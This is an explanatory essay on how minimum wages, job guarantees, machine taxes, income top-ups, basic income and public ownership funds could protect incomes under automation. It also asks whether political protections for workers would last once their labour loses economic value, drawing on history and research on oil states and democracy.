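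These cases understate the problem because weavers' children could go into other trades, which would not help if machines did those trades as well. But they also overstate it, because Britain in 1820 was a poor country where food took up most of a family's budget. An economy that could automate every job would be far richer, and supporting people without work would take a much smaller share of its output.

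## What can law and public money guarantee?

In 1808 Britain's cotton weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage, and the House of Commons refused. Very few power looms were in use then, so a minimum might have slowed the fall in weavers' pay for some years. By the 1830s power looms had spread, and the same law would have given mill owners another reason to buy them. Modern governments can also hire people, tax machines and pay people directly, and some of these measures work much better than others when machines are cheap.

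### Minimum wages

A minimum wage law stops employers from hiring people for less than a set amount, but it does not make them hire anyone. If a machine does an hour of someone's work for $12 and employers compete for staff, the wage will be about $12, and a minimum of $10 changes nothing. If the minimum is $15, employers use the machine, and people who would have worked for $12 earn nothing.

Many studies find that minimum wages eliminate few jobs or none. One explanation is that some employers face little competition for staff and pay workers less than the value of what they produce, so these employers can raise pay without layoffs. Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration*, using local minimum wage rises across the United States. They found that a higher minimum reduced employment where many employers competed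 for workers but increased it in the places with the fewest employers.

To see why, imagine a warehouse that is the only employer in a small town. It has enough work for 20 people, and each hour of work is worth $20. Ten people will work for $10 an hour, eleven for $11, and so on, and everyone gets the same pay. The warehouse hires only ten, because an eleventh would cost it $21 an hour, $11 for the new worker and a $1 raise for each of the other ten. The table shows what happens under different minimum wages, before and after a machine can do the job for $12 an hour.

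| Minimum wage | People hired without the machine | People hired with the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 at $10 | 6 at $6 |
| $11 | 11 at $11 | 11 at $11 |
| $15 | 15 at $15 | None |

Before the machine arrives, a minimum of $15 creates five jobs, because the warehouse can no longer hold pay down by hiring fewer people. Afterwards, a worker saves the warehouse only $12 an hour, so the same minimum eliminates every job. A minimum of $11 still nearly doubles both pay and employment. The encouraging evidence from powerful employers therefore supports a minimum below the machine's cost, but is of little use in judging one above it. As machines get cheaper, the useful minimum falls too, possibly below what people can live on.

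There is some direct evidence that employers respond to minimum wages by automating. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) used records of American factories' robot imports from 1992 to 2021 to compare similar firms on either side of state borders. It found that a 10% higher minimum wage made robot adoption about 8% more likely, so if 50 factories in 1,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, about 54 would with the higher minimum. *People versus machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) found that minimum wage rises between 1980 and 2015 reduced the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled Americans. Low-skilled people in such jobs also became more likely to end up out of work or in a worse job.

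These effects are modest because robots could replace only some workers, often at considerable expense. A minimum wage could do more damage if machines improved quickly. *The AI Layoff Trap* explains that falling wages normally slow automation, because firms save less by replacing lower-paid workers. A binding minimum wage prevents this slowing by stopping wages from falling further.

### A job for anyone who wants one

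A government can instead offer work at a fixed wage to anyone who asks. This raises people's reservation wage, the lowest wage they will accept. A labourer who can earn 300 rupees digging a public pond has no reason to weed a farmer's field for 250, so the farmer has to pay more even if the labourer never takes the public job. If the farmer won't hire at the higher wage, the labourer can still work on the pond.

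The largest scheme of this kind is in rural India, where it employed people from 51 million households in 2016. A 2005 law let each household claim up to 100 days of unskilled manual work a year. *Workfare or welfare?* (Imbert, 2018) summarises research by Imbert and John Papp that compared districts that started the scheme early with those that started later. Rural wages rose by 5%, and each extra day of public work replaced a day of other work, including work on people's own farms and at home.

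The higher wages may account for up to half of what the rural poor gained from the scheme. Households that hire labourers lost money, which Imbert thinks may explain some of the opposition to it. The scheme also led to a 22% fall in seasonal migration from the seven states that ran it best, which pushed up wages in the cities that relied on those migrants. But migrants from other states took many of their places, and urban wages rose by only 0.5% overall. A guarantee that covers only some regions therefore does little for workers in places where people from other regions can come to look for jobs.

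Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, studied a reform that improved the Indian scheme and reached some randomly chosen sub-districts before others. The reform raised the earnings of participating households by 14% and cut poverty by 26%. Only 14% of the extra income came from the scheme itself. The rest came from other work, because private wages and employment both rose.

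This conflicts with Imbert and Papp's finding that public work displaced private work day for day. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since working a day less on one's own farm is not the same as losing a job. Muralidharan and colleagues also found that employment grew more in villages where a few people owned most of the land. Like the warehouse, those landowners can no longer hold pay down by hiring fewer people once labourers have a better alternative. The number of local businesses outside farming also grew, perhaps because people had more to spend. The effect on jobs also depends on the season, and Breza and colleagues found that the original scheme displaced farm jobs only where labour was already fairly scarce.

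*Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (Imbert and Mejia-Mantilla, 2021) studies a public works programme in Addis Ababa that started in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. It estimates that covering the whole city would raise private wages by 18.6%. That figure relies on a model of how people commute, but it is in the same direction as the Indian results. The effect probably lasts only as long as the programme does. J-PAL's review *Public works programs and labor market outcomes* (2024) concludes that participants' labour market prospects are usually no better several years later, though many participants have more savings and assets.

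All this evidence comes from places where employers still needed people. Even there, the World Bank's *Short-term effects of India's employment guarantee program on labor markets* (2016) reports that some farmers hired less labour after the scheme arrived and used more machinery, fertiliser and family labour. If a machine could weed for 190 rupees a day and the scheme guaranteed workers 300, farmers would have no reason to hire anyone to weed. Workers would still get their 300 rupees, but the government would have to pay all of it, and the gains from higher private wages would disappear.

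The government would also be paying for work that a machine could do. Suppose a village pond takes 1,000 days of labour to dig by hand, which costs 300,000 rupees in wages, while an excavator could dig it for 50,000. With the same budget, the government could hire the excavator and give the villagers 250 rupees for each day they would have spent digging. They would get 50 rupees a day less but have the day free. Many people would accept that, especially if they had a farm or children to look after.

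### India's new guarantee

India repealed the 2005 law on 1 July 2026 and replaced it with the Viksit Bharat – Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act. PIB's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026), a set of questions and answers from the government's press office, lists the main terms. Each rural household can now claim 125 days of work a year. Anyone who does not get work within 15 days of applying is entitled to an allowance of at least a quarter of the wage for the first 30 days, and at least half after that. The rules exclude labour-displacing machines "as far as practicable", so projects would usually have to use workers instead of the excavator.

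The new wage is at least 300 rupees a day and averages 327, about 10% more than before, according to *VB-G RAM G Act* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. A household that got all 125 days of work at 300 rupees would earn 37,500 rupees a year, or about 26 rupees a day for each member of a family of four. The scheme sets a floor for the daily wage, but a family could not live on these earnings alone.

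The law also weakens the floor in two ways. State governments must suspend public works during sowing and harvesting so that farmers can find labour, which removes the labourers' alternative just when farmers need them most. PARI's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* points out that the central government used to fund the scheme according to demand but now gives each state an allocation. If the money runs out, labourers may find it hard to use their legal right to work.

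A higher wage does little for people who get fewer days of work. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, wages under the old scheme rose in 2025–26, but the average household earned 1,574 rupees less from it than the year before because there was less work (LibTech, 2026). By late October 2026, the new scheme had provided 317 million days of work to about 22 million households, or about 14 days per household, according to official figures in Prokerala's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026). However, the scheme was less than four months old, and the period included a sowing season.

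### Jobs that only people may do

A law could also forbid machines from doing certain work. Without such a law, a preference for human service keeps people in work only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines do better, and have enough money to pay them (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*). A ban makes the first two conditions unnecessary, but someone still has to pay for the human work.

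If a machine that costs $14,000 a year could replace someone who earns $60,000, reserving the job for a human costs customers or taxpayers $46,000 a year, almost enough to give three people $16,000 each. Reserving jobs can also cause other harm. Korinek and Juelfs note that well-designed artificial judges might be less biased than human ones, and that self-driving vehicles may kill far fewer people than human drivers do, in which case reserving driving for humans would lead to more deaths.

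Reserving work for people also does not guarantee that it pays well. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a person has to switch on the machines every morning, but human labour is otherwise of little use. Human labour is therefore essential, but if a million people can press the switch and only a few are needed, competition between them drives the wage below subsistence. A government could prevent this by limiting who may do the job, as taxi licences do, but that would protect only the licence holders.

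### Who pays a tax on machines?

Because the cost of a machine caps the wage of anyone who competes with it, a tax on machines raises the cap. Suppose a town uses 1,000 hours of work a day, 100 from people and 900 from machines, and an hour costs $8 either way. If the government taxes machines at $7 an hour, an hour of work costs $15. Buyers cut back to 800 hours, and people still do 100 of them.

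| | Gain or loss per day |
| --- | --- |
| Workers, who earn $7 more an hour | +$700 |
| Government, which taxes 700 machine hours | +$4,900 |
| Buyers, who pay more and buy less | –$6,300 |
| Total | –$700 |

The missing $700 is the value of work that nobody does any more. Some buyers would have paid $12 for an hour of work that costs $8 to provide, but the tax stops them. Workers are also buyers, so higher prices offset part of their wage gain. The tax is a roundabout way to raise wages when people do only a small part of the work. Most of the money goes to the government, and whether workers end up better off depends mainly on how it uses the revenue.

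The loss may be larger in the long run, because a tax on machines discourages firms from building more of them. Korinek and Juelfs prefer taxes on activities that harm others and on things whose supply does not shrink when taxed, above all land. Land looks especially suitable if machines multiply until land becomes scarce, because landowners would then collect a growing share of income without earning it.

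During the transition, some workers will gain from AI. Jackson and Kanik show that taxing the people who build AI could compensate the people AI replaces, and that the tax needed depends on the goal. The next table gives a simplified version with invented figures for two groups of equal size, in which everyone earned $50,000 before AI.

| Stage | Pay of replaced workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders that restores $50,000 | Tax on builders that makes incomes equal |
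| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | $40,000 | $80,000 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Middle | $20,000 | $150,000 | 20% | 43% |
| Late | $10,000 | $800,000 | 5% | 49% |

The tax rate needed to keep replaced workers as well off as before first rises and then falls, because the pay of the engineers who build the technology eventually grows much faster than the workers' shortfall. Sharing the gains equally requires a higher rate at every stage. Taxing pay doesn't reduce output here because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same hours whatever the tax. Under full automation there would be no highly paid engineers left to tax, so the money would have to come from the owners of machines, land and other assets.

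If a single company controls AI, a government could also tax its profits to compensate the workers AI replaces. In Jackson and Kanik's model, these profits are at first smaller than the workers' losses, and the tax covers those losses in full only later. A government that relied on this tax alone would therefore be short of money in the early years.

Some AI companies say they expect to pay more tax. Jackson and Kanik quote a 2026 proposal from OpenAI to rely more on revenue from capital, for instance through higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, or a levy on lasting profits from AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that the solution will involve taxing people like him and perhaps AI companies specifically. How much these suggestions would cost depends on the tax rates, which neither OpenAI nor Amodei specifies in these statements.

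### Topping up low pay

Governments can let the market set wages and top them up with public money. The most notorious attempt began in 1795, when bread was very expensive. Magistrates in Berkshire met at Speenhamland and drew up a scale of minimum incomes for poor labourers, based on the price of bread. When a large loaf cost a shilling, a man was to have 3 shillings a week for himself and 1 shilling and 6 pence each for his wife and children. If his family earned less than that, the parish would pay the difference out of local taxes.

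For a couple with two children, the scale guaranteed 7 shillings and 6 pence. A labourer who earned 6 shillings got another 1 shilling and 6 pence from the parish. If the farmer cut his pay to 4 shillings, the parish paid 3 shillings and 6 pence, and the family was no worse off. The labourer had nothing to gain by holding out for better pay, and the farmer could pass part of his wage bill to his neighbours.

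A Royal Commission concluded in 1834 that allowances like these had lowered wages and made labourers idle, and Parliament responded with a much harsher Poor Law. More than a century later, the economist Mark Blaug argued that the Commission had reversed cause and effect. He thought parishes gave relief in response to low pay and winter unemployment in the grain-growing counties, and that the relief was usually too small to have changed much. George Boyer later argued that the farmers who hired labour and ran the parishes used relief to keep their harvest workers alive through the winter, partly at the expense of taxpayers who employed nobody.

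Blaug's explanation fits the history of threshing machines, which spread in those counties and took away winter work. But the Speenhamland scale was a flawed design, because making up the whole of any shortfall gives employers with power over wages a reason to pay less. A top-up of 50 cents for every dollar earned avoids the worst of this, because a worker whose pay falls by $1 loses $1.50 in total. Employers may still gain something, since the top-up attracts more people into low-paid work, which pushes wages down.

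Workers keep all of a wage top-up when a machine can do the same job. If the machine costs $12 an hour, competing employers will pay a person $12 however many people apply, so a $3 top-up goes entirely to the worker. Unlike a minimum wage, it gives people $15 an hour without putting them out of work. But the top-up has to grow as machines get cheaper. Once the machine costs $2 an hour, the government has to spend $13 to get someone to do an hour of work worth $2.

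### Income without work

If work is worth that little, it may be better to pay people and let them stop. Korinek and Juelfs build their case for this on a simple account of when a person should work. Let c₀ be what someone needs to survive, w what they could earn in a year of full-time work, and T their income from other sources. If w + T is less than c₀, they die. If T alone is less than c₀, they have to work. Once T is higher than c₀, they have a choice, and they work only if the job pays at least their

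reservation wage = (value of the first bit of free time given up) / (value of an extra dollar)

The richer people are, the less an extra dollar is worth to them, so the reservation wage rises with T, their income from other sources. Under one common measure of satisfaction, and with survival costs of $2,000 a year, someone with $12,000 from other sources might refuse any full-time job that paid less than $5,000, and someone with $42,000 might refuse any that paid less than $20,000. Public payments therefore create a wage floor of their own. People are better off when they can refuse low-paid work, but employers may still offer no jobs that pay more than this floor.

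Suppose two people would each value a free year at $15,000, but one produces $60,000 worth of goods a year and the other $10,000. If the second stops working, the economy loses $10,000 in goods and gains free time worth $15,000. If the first stops, it loses $60,000 in goods for the same gain. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that as machines take over, society should phase out work starting with the people who produce least and like their jobs least. Someone who produces only $10,000 but loves the work should carry on, because a year off would be worth little to them.

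This is the reverse of benefit systems that require people with poor job prospects to work in return for support. An unconditional payment lets people decide for themselves whether to stop working. Officials could not make that choice well, because they cannot see how much other people enjoy their jobs. People with dull, badly paid jobs leave first, while those who love their work, such as a dedicated surgeon, stay.

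The calculation maximises total well-being and assumes that income can go to anyone, whether or not they work. But people who keep working may not accept paying for those who have stopped. That objection is strong while taxes come mainly from wages, and weaker once they come mainly from machines. Work can also have benefits that workers ignore when they decide whether to quit, such as friendships, a structure to the day and perhaps a more stable society. Korinek and Juelfs accept that this could justify encouraging people to work. They expect society to find better ways to provide these benefits, but they call this a conjecture.

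They also argue that generous payments raise wages, because fewer people look for work and employers have to compete for those who do. This is plausible in jobs that machines cannot do, but it fails where machines are perfect substitutes, because an employer who can't hire a person for what a machine costs or less buys another machine.

### What it would cost

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) puts the average return to labour at about 20 times what people need to subsist. If half the population works and wages are 60% of national income, national income per person is about 17 times subsistence. Giving everyone a subsistence income would take 6% of national income. In an economy ten times as large, with the same population and cost of living, it would take 0.6%.

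Subsistence in this sense is a very low standard, though. The official American poverty line for a person living alone is around $16,000 a year, and national income is roughly $80,000 per person. The table uses these round figures and assumes that everyone, including children, gets the payment.

| Yearly payment to each person | Share of national income today | Share in an economy ten times larger |
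| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000, enough for bare survival | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| $16,000 | 20% | 2% |
| What $16,000 buys today, if those goods become ten times as expensive | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of average income | 20% | 20% |

A fifth of national income is about what rich countries already spend on pensions, benefits and public health care. They could not simply redirect that money, because people who are old or seriously ill often get much more than $16,000 a year in support. Most of the money for the payment would have to come from new taxes, although many people would get back roughly what they paid in. If it all came from a tax on capital income, and capital income was 40% of national income, the tax would have to take half of that income.

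The same payment is cheap in the larger economy, even if wages have vanished and all income goes to owners. The third row shows the main economic danger. If demand from data centres and robot factories drives up the price of land, energy and food, a fixed payment could stop covering the basics, so it would have to rise with the cost of living. The last row is a matter of choice. People who get $16,000 a year when the average income is $800,000 would survive, but they might well consider themselves very poor.

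A guaranteed payment could be hardest to fund during the transition. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse after about three years. If output had grown by only 50% by then, a payment of $16,000 would take 13% of national income while income tax revenue from wages was falling sharply.

Poor countries would find a guaranteed payment harder to fund. Where average income is $2,500 a year, a payment of $500 per person takes a fifth of it. A tenfold increase in output would help such a country as much as any other, but it might not happen there. If foreign companies own the machines, much of the new income goes abroad, where the poor country's government cannot tax it.

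### Owning a share of the machines

People could also receive income as owners. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. To pay everyone $16,000 a year at a return of 4%, a fund would need $400,000 per person. That is five years of American national income, so no government could build such a fund quickly out of taxes.

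A much smaller fund might be enough if it existed before AI made capital more valuable. If a public fund owned 5% of the country's capital today, when capital earns 40% of national income, it would earn $1,600 a year for each person. In an economy ten times as large where capital earned all the income, it would earn $40,000 per person. The fund would have to reinvest part of this to keep its 5% stake. If it reinvested 56%, the share of output that goes into investment in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, it could pay each person $17,600 a year.

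The result depends on what the fund owns. A broad mix of assets is safer than shares in AI companies alone, because compute may earn very little per chip once it is plentiful, while land and energy become the scarce resources. A fund that held only AI companies could then miss most of the income it was meant to share.

Governments could give the shares to individuals instead, which would make it harder for a later government to take back the money. But people who are short of cash tend to sell. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them for very little, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Governments could prevent this by banning sales of the shares or by holding them in a fund that paid people only dividends, but people would then depend more on the government that ran the scheme.

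## Would political protection last if owners no longer needed workers?

Minimum wages, job guarantees and public payments all need a government willing to maintain them. The Parliament that turned down the weavers in 1808 faced little electoral pressure from them. Over the next century and a half, workers in rich countries won the vote, pensions and unemployment insurance, partly because they could strike or revolt and because governments relied on them to pay taxes and fight wars. Full automation would remove most of that leverage, so political floors may depend on labour keeping its economic value.

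### Why the rich gave away the vote

Rich elites could expect higher taxes if they let the poor vote, yet many did so. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that these elites wanted to prevent revolution, and that the poor would not have believed their promises of redistribution without the vote.

Suppose a country has 10 rich people who each earn 110 a year and 90 poor people who each earn 10. The highest workable tax rate is 40%, because beyond that people would switch to work that the government cannot tax. A revolt would destroy 45% of the economy and leave the rest to the poor. The numbers are invented, but the choices come from Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

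| | Each poor person gets | Each rich person gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No transfers | 10 | 110 |
| A 40% tax, with the proceeds split equally | 14 | 74 |
| Revolt | 12.2 | 0 |

The poor would rather have the transfers than revolt, and the rich would rather pay than lose everything. But the poor can organise a revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a slump or after a war. If the chance comes one year in ten and the rich pay only in those years, the poor will average 10.4, which is worse than revolting while they can. A promise to keep paying is worth little, since the rich will have no reason to honour it once the danger has passed. If the poor get the vote, they can set the tax themselves every year.

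A stronger workers' movement makes the vote less necessary. If the poor could revolt in three years out of four, transfers in those years alone would bring their average to 13, which they would accept without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state and its elite kept power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

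When Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he opposed universal suffrage and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Captain Swing riots, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines, had spread across the countryside months before. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards pro-reform candidates in the 1831 election. By their most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the national swing.

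The labourers who rioted got no vote from the reform, which mainly benefited people with property. Fear was also not the only motive. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck looked at how members of Parliament had voted on the bill a few weeks before that election. Peaceful campaigning, mass support and the members' own political advantage all influenced the vote. Violence in towns had some influence, but rural violence had none. Riots seem to have frightened nearby voters more than the politicians in London.

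Further reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave many working men the vote, and redistribution followed. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Between 1906 and 1914, a Liberal government introduced state pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values explain women's suffrage better than any threat of revolution, but they note that giving women the vote did not shift much money from rich to poor.

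If armed robots protected the rich so that no revolt could ever succeed, the poor in this model would get neither transfers nor votes. But the model can't be used to predict whether people who already have the vote would keep it, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume, for simplicity, that an elite can never take it back. That assumption does not always hold. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851, even though French employers needed workers as much as ever.

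### A government that could do without its people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will stop investing in people. A government that depends on income tax has a financial reason to build schools and roads, because workers with better education and transport earn more and pay more tax. If most of its revenue comes from data centres, spending on schools brings it no financial return. Drago and Laine compare this to the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries with oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed.

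If taxes on AI companies came to provide as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia, Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse was setting in. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on all companies provided 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that does not assume anyone wants to harm the public. Governments answer to people through elections, but also because they depend on officials to carry out policies and on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. As AI takes over these jobs, each replacement may look like a sensible way to save money, but together they remove the public's informal influence over the state.

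Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for incomes. People might stay well off in absolute terms while owning and controlling an ever smaller part of the economy. Or they might struggle to afford basic goods, because AI firms outbid them for land and energy and nobody in power has a reason to step in. Public payments could prevent the second outcome for as long as they lasted. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the government's cooperation for their income, instead of the government depending on theirs for its tax revenue.

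Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worst case in which the rich withdraw from the economy. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays wages and buys food, and the government taxes all of these. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household, there would be no sales or wages to tax. The government could still tax the land and the robots, which are hard to hide. The family would escape tax only if the government were too weak, or too friendly with the family, to change the tax system.

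### What oil did to democracy

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of these predictions, because their governments can raise a lot of money with little help from their citizens. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. They argued that earlier studies had compared countries that differed in too many other ways.

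In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the data from the published version of that study and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate as other dictatorships. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with significant production, and five times as often when only the larger producers were counted as oil states.

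Their explanation is a change in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments took over the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and rulers suddenly had a large income they could use to cut taxes and reward supporters. This explanation fits the timing well, although other things also changed around 1980.

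Other studies mostly agree that oil helps dictators stay in power. *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (Brausmann and Grieg, 2023) found that a giant oil or gas discovery cuts an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50%. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled earlier results and found a meaningful negative link between oil and democracy, which varied a lot between regions and types of institution. But *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports that researchers still disagree about whether the political resource curse exists.

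There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares countries after their peak in oil discoveries with an estimate of how they would have developed otherwise. Democracy scores were 8% lower on average, but India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Institutions also matter within a democracy. Brazil distributes offshore oil royalties among its municipalities nearly at random. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) found in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* that the money helped mayors win re-election where institutions were weak.

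This evidence is more reassuring about AI's effects in countries like Norway or Canada than in dictatorships. The change in the 1970s suggests that it also matters who collects the income from AI. If private companies kept most of it, governments would resemble the oil states of the 1950s, which depended on powerful foreign firms. Those governments might have too little money to support their citizens, rather than so much that they could ignore them. Carvalho expects AI companies to gain a say in government spending in return for paying most of the tax.

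### Why some oil states looked after their people

Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Neither was a democracy, and each had been ruled by one man since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI models, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

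Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt, which gave rulers a reason to buy the public's support. Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict the same. If AI makes revolts hopeless, rulers would lose that reason, and Drago and Laine therefore expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to neglect their people.

The Gulf also offers evidence that people can receive more than their labour would earn. In Qatar, foreigners do nearly all the work in private companies, while the small minority of residents who are citizens receive free health care and well-paid government jobs. The economy could hardly function without the foreigners, yet they get far less. Citizenship has been worth more there than economic usefulness. However, Qatar's rulers still need some citizens to serve as loyal officials and soldiers, and supporting a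 small group is cheap.

Norway put much of its oil income into a public fund without needing the threat of a revolt, and the fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. It had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a free press decades before it found oil. Most other rich democracies would also start with working institutions if AI came to provide most of their revenue. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and people still staff its hospitals, police and army. Its experience shows that voters can keep control of a large windfall while the country needs their work. No country has yet tested whether voters could keep that control once it no longer needed their work.

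Alaska's dividend is a better guide to how a payment might shrink over time. The state legislature set the 2026 payment at $1,000 plus $200 towards energy costs for each of nearly 600,000 residents, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The formula in state law would have paid about $3,900 (Keithley, 2026, *PFD cuts leave money on the table*). Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, writes in *Once you see the math on this, you can’t unsee it* (2026) that legislators have mostly covered budget deficits since fiscal year 2018 by holding back part of the dividend.

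The fund has grown to $91.9 billion and provides about two thirds of the money that the legislature can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature can shrink the dividend by an ordinary vote. Much of the withheld money pays for public services, which also benefits residents. But nearly every voter gets the dividend, and by Keithley's calculation the cuts cost 80% of families more than the alternatives would. Voters have still let the cuts continue for years, so a universal payment can lose most of its value even if nobody abolishes it or takes away the vote.

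### Reasons to expect the floor to survive

As output grows, a floor under incomes becomes easier to afford. If the American economy were a hundred times as large and the cost of living stayed the same, the yearly payment of $16,000 per person considered earlier would take only 0.2% of national income. Owners would have little to gain from refusing to pay it. Voluntary donations might even be enough. If a tenth of the owners received a tenth of all income, they could fund the whole payment by giving away 2% of their income.

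A low cost does not guarantee that a floor will be provided, though. The rulers of Equatorial Guinea could have saved many children with a small part of their oil money. Rich countries give well under 1% of their income in foreign aid, although they could do far more for the world's poorest people. Those people cannot vote in the rich countries, and citizens who lost their political power might be treated the same way. If land and energy become scarce, the floor may not even get cheaper.

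Drago and Laine also worry that a country which pays its citizens will fall behind one which puts everything into AI. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, which invests 56% of its output and grows by 18% a year, gives an idea of this effect's size. If such a country diverted 2% of output from investment to pay its citizens, its growth would slow to 17%. After 30 years, a rival that paid nothing would be about 29% larger. That might matter in an arms race, but it would not ruin the more generous country. If the money came out of what owners consume instead, growth would not slow at all.

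Voters also support many people who do not work. Pensioners cannot gain much by striking and are unlikely to start a revolution, yet they receive some of the largest payments governments make. Carvalho, who is otherwise very pessimistic, thinks ending Social Security, the American state pension, is politically impossible today. But most pensioners worked and paid in for decades, and most workers hope to become pensioners, so both groups have an interest in keeping pensions. Children have parents who vote, and will one day work and pay taxes themselves. Under full automation, nobody would support others by working, so voters would need another basis for deciding what people deserve.

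Trammell thinks full automation could even lead to more equal incomes, because it removes one reason for putting up with inequality. A surgeon who pays 80% tax on extra earnings may work less and treat fewer patients. A robot surgeon does the same amount of work whatever tax its owner pays. Voters who now accept high incomes because they encourage people to work would have less reason to accept them.

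This is a good argument about effort, but a heavy tax on machines, unlike a tax on land, would still discourage owners from building more machines. Trammell also assumes that voters decide how much to redistribute. The argument explains why a majority might want more redistribution, but Drago and Laine doubt that the majority would still be able to get it.

A government that voters can remove has a reason to look after them even if they produce nothing. Whether voters could still remove it depends on who enforces election results. Today, a president who loses an election has to leave partly because soldiers, judges and officials would refuse to help the president stay. If machines did those jobs and obeyed only the president, the public would lose this protection even if no voting law changed. Concentrated control over automated police and armies therefore seems a bigger danger to incomes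 than any loss of tax revenue from workers.

### Winning protection while labour still matters

Workers may soon be in the same position as the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, who have power now but expect to lose it. They would need to use that power to secure lasting gains, because a temporary payment could stop once the power was gone. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* reaches the same conclusion about taxes on AI, and recommends that governments pass them before they lose the incentive to do so.

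Early political action could also make later action easier. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that places which gained seats in Parliament in 1832 went on to petition it more, partly because local groups became better organised. Losing representation had the opposite effect. People who have a say get into the habit of using it, and losing some of that say early may make later losses harder to resist.

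In the TIME essay *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, Drago and Laine prefer wide ownership of AI to a basic income that "might never come". Ownership is probably harder to undo than a yearly payment, because the same law protects small and large shareholders, and seizing the small holdings would alarm the large shareholders, who have the most to lose. But governments have often respected some people's property and not others', as the colonial land seizures in Africa showed. Wide ownership also wouldn't last if people sold their shares heavily, as they did after Russia's voucher scheme. A public fund avoids that problem, but Alaska's example shows that the law would have to protect the payments as well as the fund.

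Workers could find it hard to use their power in time. In several of the models described earlier, pay rises until shortly before it collapses, because the last jobs that machines cannot do become very valuable. Workers would then have the most power to demand lasting protection when they felt the least need for it. British reform came when people were frightened or hungry. A sharp recession, for example, helped bring about the 1867 act. If a similar recession comes only after machines have taken over the essential work, strikes will no longer stop that work.
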